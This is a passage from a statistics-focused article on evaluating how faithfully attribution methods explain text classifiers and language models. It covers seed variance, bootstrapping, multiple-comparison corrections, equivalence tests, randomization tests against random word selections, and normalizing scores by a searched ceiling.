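where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With s = 0.25 and Δ = 0.013, this gives about 2,900 texts. With the seed standard deviation of 0.0047 in place of s, the same formula gives two seeds. Both figures are correct calculations, but the two seeds would establish a lead only on the 500 texts at hand.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns about this kind of substitution. It compares two training configurations whose scores have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each configuration, while 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. The standard deviation has to come from independent training runs, because the spread between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a finite test set, would give a meaningless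 number of runs.

Sometimes the test set is too small for any number of seeds to be enough. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares a network with memory to one without on grid-world navigation tasks. On a fixed set of test maps, detecting a gap of 20 points takes 3 seeds, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43. For claims about new maps, however, having only 64 test maps left the score of the network without memory uncertain by more than the target of ±5 points, so only more maps could have helped.

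### How poorly a few seeds measure the spread

A standard deviation calculated from a few values is very uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for its true value depends only on the observed standard deviation and the number of seeds.

| Seeds | Lower limit (× observed) | Upper limit (× observed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
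| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 |

Three seeds can agree closely by chance, so their agreement is weak evidence of stability. In the constructed case, the observed standard deviation of 0.0047 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.0028 to 0.0136. The lead of "2.7 standard deviations" could therefore be 4.6 true standard deviations or slightly less than one.

Verma and colleagues treat their own measurements of spread as only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate of the noise. Their text mentions three seeds, but their table captions mention five. The true spread could be 6.3 times the reported one with three seeds and 2.9 times with five.

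Using only three seeds can also give the wrong direction for an effect. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compared two resampling methods with 100 seeds, then looked at only three of them. Which method was ahead often varied among the three seeds, and even when one method was ahead on all three, the other was sometimes ahead on average over the 100.

There is no reason to stop at three random draws when each takes little compute. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which studies how to shrink a benchmark by keeping only some of its questions, reports random selection over 10,000 seeds. A faithfulness test needs more compute because each draw requires running the model again on every text, but ten draws are still feasible for most classifiers.

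### Paired differences and bootstrapping

The interval of −0.009 to 0.035 depends on pairing the method's score with the random score on the same text. Some texts lose their label easily whichever words are removed, which raises both scores. Subtracting one from the other cancels this shared effect. Suppose the method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across texts and the random scores 0.28. Treating them as scores from two unrelated sets of texts would widen the interval from ±0.022 to ±0.036, and reaching the paired precision would then require about 2.7 times as many texts.

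Bootstrapping gives a similar interval without assuming a normal distribution, and it also works for measures that are not simple averages. The researcher draws 500 texts at random from the original 500, with replacement, keeping each text's method score and random scores together. The researcher then recalculates the lead and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. It includes the uncertainty from the random baseline draws, because those draws affect the difference on each text. If several inputs come from one document, the bootstrap should draw whole documents, because those inputs are not independent.

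A claim about a kind of model, rather than one trained model, requires resampling training runs as well as texts. Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons of two training methods with no true difference, setting the variation between runs high relative to the noise from the test items. A 95% bootstrap interval that resampled only the items included zero about 53% of the time, and averaging more runs did not help. An interval that resampled both runs and items included zero 84% of the time with two runs per method, and about 95% of the time with five to eight.

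### What published standard deviations support

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, which selects whole sentences, reports its scores over three seeds. Its combined measure is how well a generated sentence is preserved when the model receives only the selected sentences, minus how well it is preserved when they are removed. These are some of the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writing short biographies from lists of facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama itself rated the sentences' importance directly.

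| Sentences selected by | Combined score (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 ± 0.011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 ± 0.004 |
| ESCI, the study's own method | 0.108 ± 0.004 |
| Llama itself | 0.066 ± 0.004 |
| Random selection | −0.244 ± 0.009 |

All four methods clearly beat this random baseline. Even if the true standard deviation were 6.3 times the reported 0.009, it would be small compared with the difference of 0.31 between Llama and random selection. But part of that difference may come from the number of sentences selected, because the baseline draws its importance scores from a fixed distribution and does not match the number each method selected. A very short selection lowers the combined score by itself, since the model receives little text when given only the selection and nearly all of the text when the selection is removed.

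The order of the top three is much less certain. LIME leads ESCI by 0.023, which looks large compared with the standard deviations, but the table doesn't include an interval over biographies.

The standard deviation in the random row may not measure variation between random draws. Another measure in the same study uses the model's own probabilities and involves no newly generated text. All of its standard deviations are 0.000, including the one for random selection. Drawing new random sentences for each seed would almost certainly have changed at least one of the measure's averages in the third decimal place. The seeds therefore probably changed the generated text but not the random selection.

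Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, explicitly uses standard deviations to measure how much a benchmark's own randomness changes its score. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret, and researchers use benchmark scores to decide which autoencoder is best. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same autoencoder, so nothing else could change the score. These are four of his results.

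| Benchmark score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, top 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column shows how much the scores of two single runs must differ before benchmark noise becomes an unlikely explanation. This threshold is 3.93 standard deviations, which is the multiplier for five runs (2.78) times √2, because both scores are noisy. A lead of 0.05 would exceed the threshold only on the top two benchmarks.

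Low benchmark noise does not show that one autoencoder design is better than another. Chanin also trained four similar designs with three seeds each. The designs differed clearly enough to rule out chance on only seven of 34 scores. On nine others, a different design scored best with each of the three seeds.

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe such features in words, reports both seed spread and confidence intervals. Its three main scores have standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points over four seeds. The confidence intervals for its lead over existing descriptions are much wider, at about ±4 to ±6 points, though the two sets of results seem to come from different settings and are only roughly comparable. On one score, the lead is 6.7 points with an interval from 0.7 to 12.7, but it would have looked secure if judged by the seed standard deviation of 1.8 points.

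### When researchers report the best of many methods

When many methods are tested, one of them is likely to beat random words by luck. Suppose that ten methods have no true lead over random words, their differences from random have a standard deviation of 0.25 across texts, and their errors are independent. On 500 texts, the best of the ten will lead by about 0.017 on average, more than the 0.013 in the constructed case. The chance that at least one method will have a 95% interval entirely above zero is 22%. Methods tested on the same texts usually have correlated errors, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

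The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With ten methods, it would widen each interval from ±0.022 to ±0.031. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Meister and colleagues apply to all their tests, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With either correction, researchers have to count everything they tried, including settings they left out of the paper.

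Another approach gives chance the same number of attempts. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) does this for researchers who try many prompts on a classification task and keep the best. Instead of the average accuracy of random guessing, the baseline is the expected accuracy of the luckiest of t random guessers. If F(j) is the probability that one guesser gets at most j of n answers right, all t guessers get at most j right with probability F(j)ᵗ. The expected best accuracy is therefore

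(1 ÷ n) × [(1 − F(0)ᵗ) + (1 − F(1)ᵗ) + … + (1 − F(n−1)ᵗ)]

When ten guessers each answer 100 two-way questions at random, the expected highest score is about 58%, compared with an expected score of 50% for a single guesser. The expected highest score rises with more guessers and falls with more questions.

Applying the same idea to the constructed case would mean comparing the method with the best of ten random seeds, which would score about 0.275 on average. This is too lenient because a random seed can gain only from lucky draws, while a real method may also happen to suit the 500 texts, which is the larger source of luck here. The safest procedure is to choose the best method or setting on one set of texts and compare it with random words once, on another set.

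A better rule can also strengthen a baseline without more attempts. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that, among classifiers that ignore their input, the Dutch Draw is the best on every measure that does not depend on the order of the examples, provided the examples are randomly shuffled. The counterpart for explanations would be the best rule that never consults the model, such as always selecting the first k words. Researchers would have to choose that rule on separate texts as well.

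### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

A method may be better than random even if its interval includes zero. With only 20 texts, the constructed case would give an interval from about −0.10 to 0.13, so the method could be useless or good. Several of the studies above acknowledge this about their own results. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* states that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a smaller one. Verma and colleagues removed one component of their method and saw fidelity change by less than 0.01, within the noise between seeds. They concluded that they could not detect an effect at that sample size, "not that the effect is zero".

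An equivalence test can support the stronger claim that the difference is too small to matter. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction, and the data have to rule out both possibilities. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

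The margin should be based on what difference would matter in practice, not on what the experiment can detect. Knopov and Shvai set it at 0.01 on their accuracy measure when comparing two training methods, because a smaller gain would not have justified the new method's extra complexity. For explanations, one reasonable choice is a fixed fraction of the best available method's lead over random words. For example, if that lead is 0.20 and the fraction is one tenth, the margin is 0.02, and a method with a smaller lead than that is of little use. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can make it just wide enough for the test to succeed.

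Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Knopov and Shvai ran each training method twice, and the averages were within 0.006 of each other. But given the spread between runs, a test with two runs of each method had only about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence. An 80% chance would have required about 12 runs of each, even if the methods were exactly equal. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 3,542 runs, because so few runs give little information about the spread.

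If the true lead is zero, an 80% chance of confirming equivalence requires about (2.93 × s ÷ δ)² texts, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the equivalence margin. With s = 0.25, that is about 1,340 texts for a margin of 0.02 and about 5,350 for a margin of 0.01. With 500 texts, the 90% interval extends by ±0.018, so no result could confirm equivalence within a smaller margin. The table applies a margin of 0.02 to the constructed case and to three other possible results.

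| Texts | Observed lead | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.013 | −0.009 to 0.035 | −0.005 to 0.031 | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | −0.009 to 0.013 | −0.007 to 0.011 | Equal for practical purposes |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.008 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Better than random, but too little to matter |
| 2,000 | 0.040 | 0.029 to 0.051 | 0.031 to 0.049 | Better than random by a useful amount |

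A method can have the same average as random selection without selecting words at random. In the constructed case, the method does much better than random selection on some texts and much worse on others. Its differences from the average of five random draws have a standard deviation of 0.25 across texts, compared with about 0.12 if it selected words at random.

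## How can one explanation be ranked against many random ones?

A randomization test compares one explanation with many random selections from the same text. It can therefore show whether a single explanation, such as that of one particular credit refusal, is better than chance, which a dataset average cannot. The *ICE* framework runs this test on every text and then averages the results.

### From a rank to a p-value

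The score in *ICE* is normalized score retention, which expresses what is left of the model's original score for its label as a share of the score on the whole text. When only the selected words remain, higher retention is better. The same calculation for 50 random sets of equal size gives the null distribution, the spread of scores that random selections receive. Three numbers describe where the explanation falls in it:

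- The **win rate** is the share of random sets that the explanation outscores.
- The **standardized distance** is the explanation's score minus the random mean, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores.
- The **p-value** is (1 + number of random sets at least as good) ÷ (M + 1), where M is the number of random sets.

Suppose an explanation retains 0.75 of the model's score, while 50 random sets retain 0.60 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10. Four of the random sets retain 0.75 or more. The explanation's win rate is 46/50 = 92%, its distance from the random mean is 1.5 standard deviations, and its p-value is (4 + 1)/(50 + 1) = 0.098.

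*ICE* illustrates the win rate with the phrase *a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie*. The explanation outscores 92% of the random sets when words are deleted, but only 68% when they are replaced with other words. With 50 random sets, these win rates correspond to p-values of 0.098 and 0.33. Neither is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so even a win rate of 92% is weak evidence for a single text.

The 1 in the formula counts the explanation itself as one of the possible selections. Without it, an explanation that beat every random set would have a p-value of zero, which *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows is invalid. A method that picked its words at random would beat all 50 random sets on one text in 51. Among 500 texts, about ten would have a p-value of zero by chance, and no correction for multiple comparisons could remove them.

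A low p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that the method picked its words uniformly at random. To rule out the possibility that the method merely prefers content words, researchers would have to draw the 50 random sets from content words alone.

### Short texts have few possible selections

Ten words contain 45 possible pairs. Scoring all of them takes less computation than scoring 50 random draws, and the result is exact. The best pair has a p-value of 1/45, or about 0.022. Fifty random draws cannot give a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02, however good the explanation is.

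Sampling also wastes draws on repeats. Fifty independent draws from 45 pairs produce about 30 different pairs on average, and they often include the explanation's own pair, which counts as "at least as good" as itself. The best of all 45 pairs would therefore miss the 0.05 threshold in about 31% of runs. Leaving out the explanation's own pair can make the p-value slightly too low, giving 0.0196 for a result that happens by chance 2.2% of the time.

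*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when all the random selections differ from one another and from the explanation. If repeats are allowed, the formula is still valid but tends to give p-values that are too high. Phipson and Smyth recommend drawing without repeats, which detects more real effects with the same number of draws. They also give an exact formula for draws with repeats.

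The table shows how quickly the number of selections grows when an explanation selects 20% of a text. Its last column gives the average win rate of an explanation that is itself a random selection, if ties count as losses and only identical selections tie.

| Words in text | Words selected | Possible selections | Smallest exact p-value | Chance-level win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 40.0% |
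| 10 | 2 | 45 | 0.022 | 48.9% |
| 15 | 3 | 455 | 0.0022 | 49.9% |
| 20 | 4 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | 50.0% |

The film phrase has only five words, so an exact test can't give a p-value below 0.10, whether an explanation selects one word or two. Counting commas or word fragments as separate units would add some possible selections, but such a short text would still provide little evidence about a method. Very short texts also lower the average win rate below 50% when ties count as losses. Counting each tie as half a win restores 50% as the chance level. For the p-value, ties should still count in full against the explanation.

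For texts of up to about 15 words, it is feasible to score every possible selection of words with a small classifier. Longer texts require sampling, and 50 draws are too few to judge the explanation of a single text. If an explanation truly beats 95% of random sets, its p-value from 50 draws has a standard error of about 0.03, so the estimate could easily be 0.02 or 0.10. With 1,000 draws, the standard error falls to 0.007.

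### Why 500 tests can find nothing

Testing 500 texts separately requires a correction for multiple comparisons, and *ICE* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with an error rate of 10%. *Multiple testing with discrete data* (2014) states the rule. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest position i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i ÷ m) × α

where α is the error rate. The i smallest p-values are then significant. With 500 texts and α = 0.10, the limit at position i is i/5,000.

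The smallest p-value that 50 draws can produce is 1/51, which meets this limit only from position 99 onward. The procedure therefore finds either no significant texts or at least 99. If 98 explanations beat all 50 of their random sets and the other 402 did much worse, none of the 500 would be significant.

Even a very good method can fail this test. Suppose its explanation beats 95% of all possible random sets of the same size on each of 500 texts. The table compares the number of texts the procedure requires at each p-value with the number this method would reach on average.

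| Random sets at least as good (of 50) | p-value | Texts needed at or below it | Texts expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 99 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 197 | 140 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 295 | 270 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 393 | 380 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 491 | 448 |

The method falls short in every row, and about nine in ten experiments would find no significant texts. With 200 draws per text, nearly all 500 texts would be significant. The explanations are equally good in both cases, and the extra draws only estimate their p-values more precisely.

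This matters for the BERT results in *ICE*, which cover four attribution methods on five datasets. In 17 of the 20 settings, no text had a significant result. The exceptions were plain gradients on IMDB, where 57.4% of texts had one, attention on IMDB (33.2%), and LIME on the short film-review sentences of SST-2 (11.4%). A rate of 0% could mean that the explanations were no better than random ones, or that they were good but the test used too few draws to detect it. The win rates for these settings would distinguish the two cases much better.

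LIME's 11.4%, or 57 of 500 texts, is impossible with 50 draws and the correction described above. The BERT experiments must have used more draws than *ICE* describes for its main tests, or a different correction.

The simplest remedy is more draws. When those would take too much computation, the method in *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) can estimate small p-values from fewer draws. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest random scores and extends it beyond the observed ones. The method keeps the estimated p-value above zero, and it was tested on simulated and biological data. It would not suit a ten-word text, which has only 45 scores and no unseen tail to estimate. For short texts, Heyse's variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more promising because it accounts for which p-values each test can reach. A five-word text that can never have a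 p-value as low as 0.02 then no longer makes that threshold harder for the other texts to meet.

### Win rates in seven language models

The main experiments in *ICE* cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, all small and old by current standards. They use four English tasks with 500 texts each: SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News, which involves sorting news articles by topic. Combining the models and tasks with two attribution methods, attention and gradients, gives 56 settings for each operator.

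Under deletion, the average win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 settings. *ICE* labels all of these "anti-faithful", meaning the explanations were worse than random selections. Gradients fell below 50% in 14 of their 28 settings, and attention in only four.

If every method had selected words at random, about 28 of the 56 settings would have fallen below 50%, so the count of 18 is not by itself evidence of anti-faithfulness. Evidence has to come from settings too far below 50% to be explained by chance. For a method that picks words at random, the win rate on a single text is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The average over 500 texts would lie between 47.4% and 52.6% in 95% of experiments.

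Several of the 18 settings lie within three points of 50%. On AG News, attention had a win rate of 49.4% for the DeepSeek model and 47.5% for Llama 3.1. Both results are compatible with random selection, so calling them "anti-faithful" is wrong, or at least premature. Other settings are clearly worse than chance, such as gradients for DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%) and for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%). The lowest rates came from a separate test in six other languages, where GPT-2's explanations of French film reviews won 15% to 16% of comparisons.

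*ICE* tabulates 95% intervals for five settings, all of them far from 50%. The intervals are wider than 500 texts should produce. For attention with Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the interval runs from 82.1% to 90.7%, or ±4.3 points around 86.4%. If the 500 texts were independent, win rates between 0% and 100% with that average could give at most ±3.0 points. An interval this wide would fit about 240 independent texts. With 240 texts, the range expected from random selection would extend from 46.3% to 53.7%, which would put a few more settings in doubt but not change the clear cases.

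The other labels have no statistical basis either. *ICE* uses its own thresholds, calling a setting faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60% and near-random from 50% to 55%. With 500 texts, a win rate of 54% is better than chance, but it would still be labeled near-random.

One of the main results depends on these thresholds. *ICE* repeated the attention tests with an operator that fills the gaps with retrieved words instead of closing them. Changing the operator moved the win rate across the 55% threshold in five of 28 comparisons.

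| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |

The count would be three with the line at 50% and six with the line at 60%. The size of the changes is more informative than the count. Llama 3.2's 44-point drop is about ten times the margin of its interval, and Llama 3.1's 23-point rise shows that deletion does not always give the higher score. In other cases the operator hardly mattered. For example, attention's win rate for the Qwen model on e-SNLI was 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement.

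The prompt can affect the win rate as much as the operator does. Attention's win rate for GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts for SST-2, and the win rate of gradients ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts for e-SNLI. Rationale length also had an effect. On German texts, attention's win rate for GPT-2 rose from 47.2% with 10% of the tokens selected to 66.6% with half selected. An interval computed over texts doesn't include this variation, even if it is narrow, so a win rate applies only to one combination of model, prompt, operator and rationale length.

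*ICE* also compared win rates with plausibility on e-SNLI, where people have marked the evidence. In three models, explanations that overlapped more with the marked words did not have higher win rates, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.03.

Testing an explanation against random ones is less new than *ICE* suggests when it describes existing benchmarks as lacking statistical tests. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls significance tests against random or naive explanations a common strategy and lists 15 papers on them, the earliest from 2016. *ICE* is more distinctive in repeating the comparison for each text under more than one operator.

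### What an average win rate hides

Attention's average win rate on SST-2 is 53% for both Llama models. The average alone doesn't show whether most texts were near 53% or hardly any were, since a win rate of 95% on half the texts and 11% on the other half would give the same average. If few texts were near 53%, a researcher could look for what the texts with low win rates have in common.

*ICE* gives examples of such failures for gradients with Llama 3.1 on SST-2, where the win rate averaged 46.0% but was 0% for some texts. In the *gorgeous, witty, seductive* phrase, the gradient method selected *a* and ignored the adjectives. It made the same choice in a review praising a *tender, heartfelt drama*. This resembles the position bias that Kamp and colleagues found in ModernBERT. A histogram of the win rates would reveal such a pattern without further runs of the model.

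The same problem arises outside text. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested whether hiding the most important parts of a sales history damages a forecast faster than hiding parts in random order. It did on average over 30 sales series, and the reverse test, which reveals the parts one by one, gave the same result. Individual series varied widely around the average, so the paper rightly limits its claim to the method's performance across a population of series. But it also argues that a significant result with only 30 series implies an effect that is large relative to the variation between them. With 30 series, significance at the 5% level requires an average lead over random order of only 0.37 standard deviations. If the leads were normally distributed, an attribution that barely passed could still be worse than random on about 35% of the series.

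A win rate also doesn't measure how far the explanation outscores the random sets. If all 50 random sets retain between 0.88 and 0.90 of the model's score and the explanation retains 0.901, its win rate is 100%, although the choice of words made almost no difference. An explanation that retains 0.90 when random sets retain between 0.20 and 0.40 also has a win rate of 100%.

The standardized distance solves only part of this problem. In *ICE*, gradients with Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI had a win rate of 97.2% and an average distance of 2.50, while attention with Llama 3.2 had a lower win rate (86.4%) but a larger average distance (3.77). An explanation that scored 3.77 standard deviations above the random mean on every text would normally beat almost all random sets. The average was therefore probably inflated by texts on which the random sets had nearly equal scores, because dividing by a tiny standard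 deviation makes even a small gap look large. The raw difference from the random mean isn't inflated in this way, so any table of results should include it beside the win rate.

Raw scores cannot replace the comparison with random sets. *ICE* also extends the test to chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer, by removing whole steps. Raw comprehensiveness and the win rate disagreed in 44% of 120 such settings. Some disagreement is expected because random selections can also have positive comprehensiveness, and the win rate may not have been right every time the two disagreed.

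Ties are one reason to doubt an explanation's win rate against random selections. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), who also wrote *ICE*, removed one reasoning sentence at a time and checked whether the model's answer changed. On SST-2, OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88.3% of removals, but GPT-5.4 did so after only 0.1%. For GPT-5.4, a test that looks only at the final answer would give nearly every sentence the same score, whether it was selected by an explanation or at random. The explanation's win rate would be close to 0% if ties counted as losses, which would make it look far worse than random, and close to 50% if each tie counted as half a win.

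## Does a near-random score mean the method failed or that there was little to find?

A method that scores about the same as random words may have missed the words that mattered. Or the model may have relied on so many words that no small selection could do much better than chance. To tell these cases apart, we need the ceiling, which is the best score that any selection of the same size could reach on the same measure. The normalized gap expresses the method's lead over random words as a share of the largest possible lead:

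normalized gap = (method − random) ÷ (ceiling − random)

The gap is 0 when a method scores the same as random words, 1 when it reaches the ceiling, and negative when it scores below random words. Suppose a method has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and random words score 0.27. If the ceiling is 0.33, the gap is 0.5, because the method leads by 0.03 and no selection could lead by more than 0.06. If the ceiling is 0.90, the gap is only 0.05, because the method's 0.03 lead is a small part of the 0.63 that was possible.

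Sometimes another method's higher score shows that there was something to find and the near-random method missed it. On FEVER in *ERASER*, attention barely beat random tokens on comprehensiveness, while LIME scored far higher. The ceiling is at least LIME's score, so attention's normalized gap was at most 0.02. When every method scores close to random, researchers have to search for the ceiling.

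### How the model sets the ceiling

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, use four tiny models to show why the ceiling varies. Their score is the average fall in a model's output as features are removed one by one, starting with the highest-scored. This is comprehensiveness averaged over every possible rationale length. Each model has four on/off features and outputs 1 when all are on. The table gives each model's worst and best possible scores and its random score, which is the average over all 24 orderings.

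| Model's output | Worst | Random | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 (a or b) + 0.3 (c or d) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 (a and b) + 0.3 (c and d) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

In the top two models, the weights are the features' true contributions, so a perfect explanation exists for both. A perfect explanation scores 0.275 above random orderings in the model that relies mostly on *c*, but only 0.125 above them in the model that relies on the features more evenly. If all four weights were 0.25, every ordering would score 0.625, so a perfect explanation would tie with a random one and the normalized gap would be undefined (0 ÷ 0).

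The score also depends on how features combine. In the "or" model, removing *a* changes nothing while *b* remains, as with the repeated *superb* in the earlier example. In the "and" model, removing either one is enough to lose 0.7. A random ordering on the "and" model therefore scores higher than the best possible ordering on the "or" model.

### Searching for the ceiling

An exact search is possible for short texts. Edin and colleagues score every ordering of up to 12 words. Twelve words have 479 million orderings, but the model needs to process only 4,096 texts, because each step's score depends on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Searching rationales of a single length takes even fewer texts, since a ten-word text has only 45 possible two-word rationales.

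Longer texts need a beam search, which *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) introduced for this purpose. The search tries each word as the first to remove and keeps the best B choices. It extends each of these with each remaining word in turn, again keeps the best B, and continues until it has ranked all the words. Edin and colleagues run it once for the highest score and once for the lowest, doubling B until both scores stop changing.

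This search takes on the order of B × N² runs of the model for a text of N tokens. With B = 5, BERT on an A100 GPU took about a minute for a 100-token text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. A beam of five was enough for most datasets, but the news articles in AG News needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words there matter only in combination, so a narrow search discards them too early. If the search doesn't reach the true ceiling, a method's normalized gap looks larger than it is.

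### What normalizing changed

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On the same short Yelp reviews, the best possible score was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

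They rescaled each score to (score − worst) ÷ (best − worst). (The paper's equation subtracts the best score in the numerator, which would make every result zero or negative, but its algorithm has the correct version.) Rescaling changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods. For comprehensiveness on AG News, the rank correlation between raw and rescaled results was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. For sufficiency on the longer Yelp reviews, it was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods.

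Raw scores are therefore usually good enough to rank methods on one model, but not to compare how faithful explanations are between models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare raw scores between models, including the out-of-domain study by Chrysostomou and Aletras. In that study, DeepLift beat random words by the same number of points on three sets of reviews, but its normalized gap may have changed if the ceiling moved.

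Some differences between models remained after rescaling. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best method, DecompX, scored 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Rescaling already accounts for a low ceiling, so a low ceiling cannot explain the 0.44. Edin and colleagues suggest that attribution methods make assumptions, such as independence between features, that fit this RoBERTa model badly.

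However, zero on their scale is the score of the worst ordering, not a random one. Random orderings would score 0.5, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.67 in the four tiny models, so we cannot tell from the 0.44 alone whether DecompX beat chance. The normalized gap avoids this by setting random selection to zero.

### Normalized gaps for five methods

Zhou and Shah's results are enough to calculate the gap. They explained a RoBERTa model's predictions on film-review sentences averaging 19 words, and reported results for random rankings and a beam search alongside five methods. Comprehensiveness is again averaged over all rationale lengths, while the flip rate is for removing only the top word.

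| Ranking from | Comprehensiveness | Normalized gap | Flip rate | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0 | 3.4% | 0 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.21 | 10.5% | 0.31 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.56 | 26.4% | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.59 | 16.9% | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.75 | 23.0% | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.89 | 25.5% | 0.96 |
| Ceiling | 0.740 | 1 | 26.4% | 1 |

Occlusion gives the exact ceiling on the flip rate. It removes each word separately and scores it by the fall in the prediction, so it finds a word that flips the label whenever one exists. LIME found such a word in 25.5% of the sentences, and most of the others don't contain one. Plain gradients did fail, because their gain over random selection was less than a third of the largest possible gain.

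The comprehensiveness ceiling of 0.740 is a lower bound on the true maximum, because the search was approximate and optimized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency rather than comprehensiveness alone. The five comprehensiveness gaps are therefore upper bounds. A rough ceiling is quick to compute. A search with a beam size of one reached 0.717 in 0.38 seconds per sentence, while LIME took 4.75 seconds to produce an explanation.

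Averaging the gaps of individual texts can mislead when some texts leave almost no room above chance. Suppose random words score 0.27 on two texts. On one, the ceiling is 0.28 and the method scores 0.26, a gap of −1. On the other, the ceiling is 0.87 and the method scores 0.57, a gap of 0.5. The average gap is −0.25, although the method found half of what there was to find on the only text with much room above chance. Dividing the method's total lead over random words by the total room is better, and gives 0.29 ÷ 0.61 = 0.48.

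The gap is also less precise when there is little room. In the constructed case with 500 texts, the method's lead has a margin of error of ±0.022. Dividing by a room of 0.06 gives the gap a margin of ±0.37, so a gap of 0.5 could be anything from 0.13 to 0.87. With a room of 0.63, the margin is only ±0.03. A low ceiling can therefore show that there was little to find, but measuring how much of it the method found takes many more texts.

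### Can a search break the model instead of explaining it?

A search optimizes only the score, so it may pick words whose removal leaves a fragment the model happens to misread, even though those words had little to do with the original prediction. The ceiling would then be too high, and a good method would seem to have missed a lot.

Zhou and Shah added random noise to each ranking to test whether the search had exploited quirks of the model that depend on an exact sequence of removals. If it had, a few swaps should have ruined its score. The search's score fell slightly faster than the others, but its ranking still had the best comprehensiveness when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks. They conclude that the search exploits the model at most slightly.

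This rules out fragile accidents but not robust ones. If a model reads almost any broken sentence as negative, many different orderings will score well because of that weakness. A further check is to choose the words with one operator, such as deletion, and score them with another. If the ceiling drops sharply, much of the apparent room for improvement came from the operator.

### Planting the evidence

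A more direct test for failure is to train a model that has to use a particular feature, then check whether the explanation identifies it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this in four steps.

1. Give every input a new label at random, so that nothing in the original input predicts it.
2. Alter each input according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to images labeled positive.
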